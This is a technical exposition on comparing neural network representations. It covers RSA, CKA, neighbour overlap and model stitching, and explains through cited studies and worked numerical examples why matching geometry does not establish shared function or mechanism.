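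Comparing scores across brain regions also requires a ceiling. Across regions, the vision models' RSA scores closely followed the agreement between people (R² = 0.94 for the fitted curve). A low score in a region may therefore mean that its responses are unreliable or vary between people, rather than that the model represents the images differently.

### What to report for a learned map

Four results distinguish most of the cases above: the error as FVE, the neighbour overlap with the targets, the neighbour overlap with the inputs, and the value of each after shuffling. The earlier example with a hidden coordinate shows why one or two are not enough. The input reveals u, with variance 1, but not v, with variance 0.25. The overlaps are for an item near the centre of 1,000 items, with ten neighbours and Euclidean distance:

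| Map | FVE | FVE after shuffling | Overlap with targets | Overlap with inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (u, 0), the best possible | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0.16 | 1 |
| The same plus a constant error | −0.20 | −1.80 | 0.16 | 1 |
| u plus a random second coordinate | 0.60 | −1.00 | at most 0.14 | 0.16 |

Shuffling reduces every overlap to about 0.01. In all three rows, FVE is 1.6 higher before shuffling than after, because all three maps carry the same information about u. Subtracting a constant repairs the second map, although FVE alone would suggest that it had failed. The overlap with the targets is low for all three maps and doesn't show that the first two reproduce their inputs' neighbours exactly. The overlap with the inputs shows the randomness that the third map adds.

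The overlap between the raw inputs and the targets is a useful fifth figure because it shows how much of the match existed before training. All overlaps should use the same held-out items and the same number of neighbours, and the report should give the gallery size. If a few coordinates hold most of the variance, the report should give the scores both with and without those coordinates.

The inputs and targets differ by application. In a complete autoencoder they are the same vectors, so the outputs' overlap with the inputs equals their overlap with the targets. An NLA's reconstructor takes text descriptions as input, and embedding these with a separate text model would show whether the reconstructions group activations by the wording of their descriptions or by their original neighbours. For a translated embedding, the inputs are the source model's vectors and the targets are the other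 model's vectors for the same texts. For brain responses, the inputs are the network's activations, and repeated recordings can be used to estimate the best achievable error and overlap with the targets.

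## What matching geometry does not show about function

Suppose two networks both place the items A, B, C and D at 0, 1, 2.2 and 3.2. One network's output weights produce "yes" for values above 1.6, and the other's produce "yes" for values below it. The networks disagree about every item, yet the mean squared error (MSE) between their vectors is 0, and representational similarity analysis (RSA), centred kernel alignment (CKA) and neighbour overlap all give 1. None of these measures uses the output weights.

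When predictions replace targets inside a single network, the same weights process both sets, so an MSE of 0 guarantees identical outputs, but a perfect RSA score does not. In the earlier example, prediction (a) had a perfect RSA score but put two of the four items on the wrong side of the threshold.

### Identical vectors, unrelated updates

In *The Geometry of Updates*, Sweeney (2026) proves that a similar limit applies to training. Two tasks can share exactly the same vectors and still change the output weights in unrelated ways. The construction works with one photograph and two tasks:

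1. Both tasks use the same network, which represents the photograph as a = (1, 2). One task labels it "indoor" or "outdoor" and the other "day" or "night".
2. The output layer has a row of weights for each of the four labels, but each task assigns probability only to its own two. With all weights at zero, each of those two gets 0.5.
3. The error e is the predicted probability minus the correct answer. If the photograph shows an outdoor scene by day, the errors are (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −0.5, 0.5).
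4. The gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, is each label's error multiplied by a.

| Row of weights | Gradient, indoor/outdoor task | Gradient, day/night task |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor | (0.5, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Outdoor | (−0.5, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Day | (0, 0) | (−0.5, −1) |
| Night | (0, 0) | (0.5, 1) |

The two gradients have no non-zero entries in common, so their inner product is zero. In general, for two examples with activations a and a′ and errors e and e′, the inner product of the gradients is

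$$g\cdot g'=(a\cdot a')(e\cdot e').$$

RSA, CKA, neighbour overlap and MSE depend only on the activations, so they cannot show that e · e′ is zero. Sweeney's measure of update similarity averages the square of this product over pairs of examples and normalises the result. It is 0 between the two tasks and 1 between either task and itself.

The proof covers only the output layer, and the inner product is exactly zero only if each task excludes the other's labels. If both tasks started with probability spread evenly over all four labels, the errors would be (0.25, −0.75, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25, −0.75, 0.25). Their inner product is −0.25, so the updates would partly oppose each other.

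Sweeney also tested the language model Llama-3.1-8B without this restriction. Every prompt ended with "The answer is", and only the words for the two answers varied, such as "Yes" and "No" or "True" and "False". The model computes its activation before it receives the answer, so the activation is the same whichever words follow. But fine-tuning on one pair of words helped much more with some of the other pairs than with the rest. Choosing by activation similarity identified the most helpful pair 20% of the time, which is chance. Using a score that also included the errors raised this to 66.7%, and using the errors alone raised it to 72.2%.

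Activations are more useful when the texts differ. For each of 100 kinds of text, Sweeney tried to pick the best of 24 sources of training data. Activation similarity identified the best source 46.3% of the time and the combined score 45.7%, compared with 4.2% by chance. The theorem shows that activation similarity can fail completely, but in this test it predicted transfer as well as the combined score did.

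### The same distances from different neurons

A set of activations is a table with a row for each item and a column for each neuron. RSA and CKA compare the rows, which determine what another system can decode about the items. Comparing the columns shows how individual neurons encode the items.

Removing the same neuron from two networks with the same geometry can affect them differently. Suppose one network represents two classes as (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each neuron responds to one class. Rotating these vectors by 45 degrees gives a second network with (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The distance between the classes is still 1.41, but the second neuron now responds equally to both. Without the first neuron, the original network still separates the classes as 0 and 1, but the rotated network represents both as 0.71 and can't distinguish them.

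Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, created such a difference through training. They trained small image networks to recognise handwritten digits and added a loss that pulled together the response patterns of neurons that preferred the same digit. To compare neurons, they used the Gromov–Wasserstein distance. It compares two tables of distances, C and C′, without knowing which neuron in one corresponds to which in the other:

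$$\mathrm{GW}^2=\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,i',j,j'}\big|C_{ii'}-C'_{jj'}\big|^2\,\pi_{ij}\,\pi_{i'j'},$$

where π assigns the neurons of one network to those of the other. Rescaled as a similarity, it is 1 when the two sets of neurons have the same arrangement. All the scores below compare a network with one trained without the extra loss:

| Weight on the extra loss | Accuracy | RSA | CKA | Procrustes | Similarity of neuron arrangement |
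|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.5% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 98.5% | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.943 |
| 10 | 98.4% | 0.968 | 0.982 | 0.981 | 0.466 |
| 50 | 98.3% | 0.897 | 0.936 | 0.925 | 0.284 |

The relational scores do fall, but much less than the similarity of neuron arrangement. Bertram and colleagues repeated the comparison with 20 training runs at weights of 0 and 10. RSA averaged 0.958 for the ordinary networks and 0.961 for the clustered ones, and CKA was 0.976 for both. The similarity of neuron arrangement was 0.958 for the ordinary networks and 0.502 for the clustered ones.

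There is weaker evidence that this affected the networks' behaviour. On strongly blurred digits, the ordinary networks averaged 31.8% accuracy and the clustered ones 28.2%. The difference was significant overall, but not at any single level of strong blur. The extra loss also made each neuron's responses more selective, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the neurons' arrangement from that of their selectivity.

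Bertram and colleagues found a similar pattern in recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex. They chose about 100 neurons in two ways, either spread across the full range of response types or concentrated in a few groups. RSA and CKA scores comparing each sample with the full population were close to their maximum. A nearest-neighbour classifier was more sensitive to the difference between the samples. For responses to moving stripes in one visual area, its accuracy was 0.80 with the spread-out sample and 0.20 with the concentrated one.

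Whether RSA and CKA should detect such differences depends on the question. Ignoring a rotation is reasonable when studying what information is available, but not when studying which neurons perform a computation. Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that the creators of these measures never meant them to show that two systems share a mechanism.

### Different features that vary together

Two systems can also have similar distances because they respond to different features that happen to vary together in the stimuli. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) describe one system that compares items by distance and another that compares them by angle. If birds cluster around (1, 8) and bicycles around (8, 1), the groups are 9.9 apart and their directions differ by 76 degrees. Both systems separate them,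 so their similarity tables correlate strongly. If dogs cluster around (1, 1) and aeroplanes around (8, 8), the groups are again 9.9 apart but lie in the same direction. Only the system that uses distance separates them, so the correlation is low.

They then trained image networks to rely on a single pixel. The training photographs came in ten classes, and the pixel's position indicated the class. The researchers arranged the ten positions so that the distances between them correlated above 0.9 with the distances between classes in an ordinary network. These networks classified images perfectly when the pixel was present and performed near chance when it was absent, while the ordinary network did not use the pixel.

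When the images contained the pixel, RSA scores between the two kinds of network were about as high as between two ordinary networks. The scores were much lower when the distances between pixel positions were unrelated to the ordinary network's distances, and low for every arrangement of pixel positions when the images had no pixel.

The same method worked with brain recordings. Networks that relied on a small patch in the images did as well as ordinary networks at matching activity in the monkey inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in object recognition. The monkeys had seen the images without the patch, so the match could not come from a shared response to it.

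In these experiments, the researchers used the target system's distances to place the pixel or patch, an arrangement unlikely to arise by accident in nature. In a further experiment on human brain data, Dujmović and colleagues avoided this objection by placing the pixels by category alone, with animate things far from inanimate ones and faces near other faces. The pixel networks again matched the brain data as well as ordinary networks did, while random positions gave lower scores. Any feature that follows the usual hierarchy of categories could therefore produce a similar match. Such confounds are plausible in published comparisons, but Dujmović and colleagues did not find one there.

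Better-chosen stimuli can separate the two explanations. Suppose one system responds only to shape and another only to texture, and each gives two items a distance of 0 if they match on its feature and 1 if they don't:

| Stimuli | Shape distances for the six pairs | Texture distances for the six pairs | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two smooth balls, two rough cubes | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
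| Smooth ball, rough ball, smooth cube, rough cube | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 | −0.5 |

The second set includes every combination of shape and texture, so a system that uses one feature cannot imitate a system that uses the other. Dujmović and colleagues recommend controlled experiments like this, more varied datasets, and "controversial stimuli", a method from Golan and colleagues for finding images on which models make different predictions.

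These remedies require guessing which features might be confounded, and natural photographs contain too many features to test them all. Deconfounded CKA, which subtracts the similarities between the raw images, would probably not remove the pixel's effect either, because one pixel hardly changes those similarities. The choice of stimuli, like the choice of vowel categories, can change which systems look alike, but here it also affects what a high score means.

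### Joining two networks

Model stitching tests more directly whether one network can use another's vectors. It takes the first part of one network, the sender, and joins it to the last part of another, the receiver. With R for the sender's layers, T for the receiver's and S for a fitted layer between them, the stitched network computes

$$F(x)=T\big(S(R(x))\big).$$

Only S changes during fitting, and it is usually a linear map. If F performs about as well as the receiver did, researchers count the two networks as functionally similar at that layer.

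Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, compared two ways of fitting S:

- **Direct matching** minimises the squared error between the transformed sender activations and the receiver's own activations for the same images. It uses no information about the receiver's later layers.
- **Task-loss matching** trains S so that the final output of the stitched network matches the receiver's, wherever this puts the activations in between.

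The experiments used pairs of image classifiers with the same design but different random starting weights. In ResNet-20, a standard classifier, task-loss matching gave nearly the receiver's full accuracy at most layers, and 80% of it at the worst layer. Direct matching did fairly well at many layers but failed badly at several others.

Task-loss training that started from the solution with the least squared error improved performance while moving the activations further from the receiver's. The squared error had to rise because it started at its minimum, but CKA with the receiver's activations also tended to fall. A separate test stitched a network to itself and trained S to lower CKA without harming accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7 and accuracy barely changed, much as in the manipulation experiments of Davari and colleagues.

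Matching with a larger error can give better performance. Suppose the receiver's activations have one coordinate with variance 100 that its later layers don't use, and another with variance 1 that determines the class. If S can transmit only one coordinate, direct matching transmits the first, which explains 0.99 of the variance but leaves classification at chance. Task-loss matching transmits the second, which explains only 0.01 of the variance but allows every item to be classified correctly. Csiszárik and colleagues found a milder version of this effect when they limited S to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions, where task-loss matching clearly did better.

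### Stitching that succeeds too easily

Task-loss matching can also succeed when the two representations have little in common. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, joined late layers of one network to much earlier layers of another and still reached high accuracy. They suspected that the fitted layer was finding vectors that differed from the receiver's usual input but led to similar outputs. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports that task-loss matching often rates a layer as more similar to another layer of the same network than to itself. It attributes this to the fitted layer producing vectors unlike any the receiver encountered in training.

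In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) stitched a sender trained to classify the colours of plain patches to a receiver trained to classify grey handwritten digits. They assigned each colour one of the ten digit labels, then fitted and tested S on the patches. The receiver was 99.0% accurate on digits, and the stitched network was 100% accurate on colours at every layer they tried, even though the patches contained no digits.

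Smith and colleagues then removed the sender. For each class they drew a random vector and added noise to it 6,000 times, and the resulting clusters worked as well as a trained sender's activations. They also stitched together networks trained on different kinds of data, such as birdsong and photographs.

Linear algebra explains much of this. If ten cluster centres $c_1,\dots,c_{10}$ are linearly independent, then for any ten vectors $t_1,\dots,t_{10}$ there is a matrix M with

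$$Mc_i=t_i\quad\text{for every }i.$$

M can therefore map each colour to a region that the receiver classifies as a different digit. If the clusters are tight enough, nearly every item falls in the right region. Success shows that the sender separates the classes, but not which features it uses.

Smith and colleagues departed from the usual procedure by fitting S on a task that the receiver had never learned, to rule out hidden digit information in the sender. In an earlier experiment that followed the usual procedure, every image contained both a digit and a matching colour, and networks trained on colour could again be stitched to one trained on digits.

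*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* recommends one response, direct matching, which avoids the strange rankings of layers. In the colour experiment, a perfect direct match would only reproduce the receiver's own response to a patch with no digit. But direct matching failed at some layers where task-loss matching showed that the receiver could use the sender's information, so a poor direct match does not prove that the information is missing.

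The other reply, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025), attributes the problem to ignoring each model's invariances, the changes to an input that don't alter the model's response. Recolouring an image changes the response of a network trained to recognise colours, but not that of one trained to recognise digits and ignore colour. Testing for such differences could separate models that look alike under ordinary stitching.

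Geometry does constrain stitching in the opposite direction. Suppose the receiver's output moves by at most L times the distance that its input moves. If S brings the sender's vectors close to the receiver's, then

$$\text{mean squared change in output}\le L^2\times\mathrm{MSE}.$$

A nearly perfect CKA guarantees a small error after the best shift, rotation and rescaling, so it also guarantees a good stitch if L is moderate. In deep networks L can be large, because the output may be very sensitive to a few directions. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives a related bound on the stitched network's error from kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA. The bound is compatible with the colour experiment, because it implies that similar geometry makes stitching possible but not that successful stitching requires similar geometry.

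### Changing a network and checking the scores

Another way to judge a measure is to change networks in known ways and check whether its scores follow the changes in behaviour. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) asked that a measure respond to changes that affect behaviour and not to those that don't. They varied the random starting weights and deleted principal components from the activations, among other changes. They then compared each measure's scores with differences in behaviour, such as the accuracy of a classifier trained on the activations or performance on unfamiliar kinds of input.

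Deleting components shows why measures disagree. Suppose a set of vectors has one component with variance 10 and ten components with variance 1. Deleting either the large component or all ten small ones removes half the variance. Comparing the original set with what remains gives these similarities:

| Deleted | CKA | Normalised Procrustes similarity | Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) |
|---|---|---|---|
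| Ten small components | 0.95 | 0.71 | 1 |
| One large component | 0.30 | 0.71 | 1 |

Suppose one set of vectors is a copy of the other with some principal components removed. CKA between them is then $\sqrt{\sum_{\text{kept}}\lambda^2/\sum_{\text{all}}\lambda^2}$, where λ is a component's variance, and the Procrustes similarity is the same formula without the squares. CCA matches every remaining component perfectly. Removing small components that determine the class destroys accuracy but barely lowers CKA, while removing a large component that is irrelevant to the class lowers CKA sharply without changing behaviour. Procrustes gives 0.71 whenever half the variance is removed, which falls between CKA's two values. No measure of the vectors alone can show which components a later layer uses.

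Klabunde and colleagues report that Procrustes generally tracked changes in behaviour better than CKA or a weighted version of CCA in experiments by Ding and colleagues. But Ding and colleagues found weaknesses in every measure they tested, and in some settings all of them appeared to fail. Klabunde and colleagues also describe a later study of image classifiers with deleted neurons, in which Procrustes and CKA both tracked behaviour better than CCA. In another comparison, GULP, which measures how far the predictions of ridge regressions on the two sets can differ, gave the best results, ahead of CKA and CCA. This suggests that a measure does better when its definition includes some way of making predictions from the vectors.

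*ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for more than 20 similarity measures, uses two kinds of test. One checks whether models with more similar vectors also make more similar predictions, measured, for example, by how often they disagree on individual items. Counting disagreements is stricter than comparing accuracies, since two models can both be right 90% of the time and make their mistakes on different items. The other test uses groups of models trained to differ in a known way, and checks whether a measure gives higher similarity scores to models from the same group than to models from different groups.

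The pixel networks and ordinary networks of Dujmović and colleagues could serve as two such groups. RSA would tell them apart on images without the pixel but could fail on images with a favourably placed one, so a measure's success in such a test also depends on the items tested.
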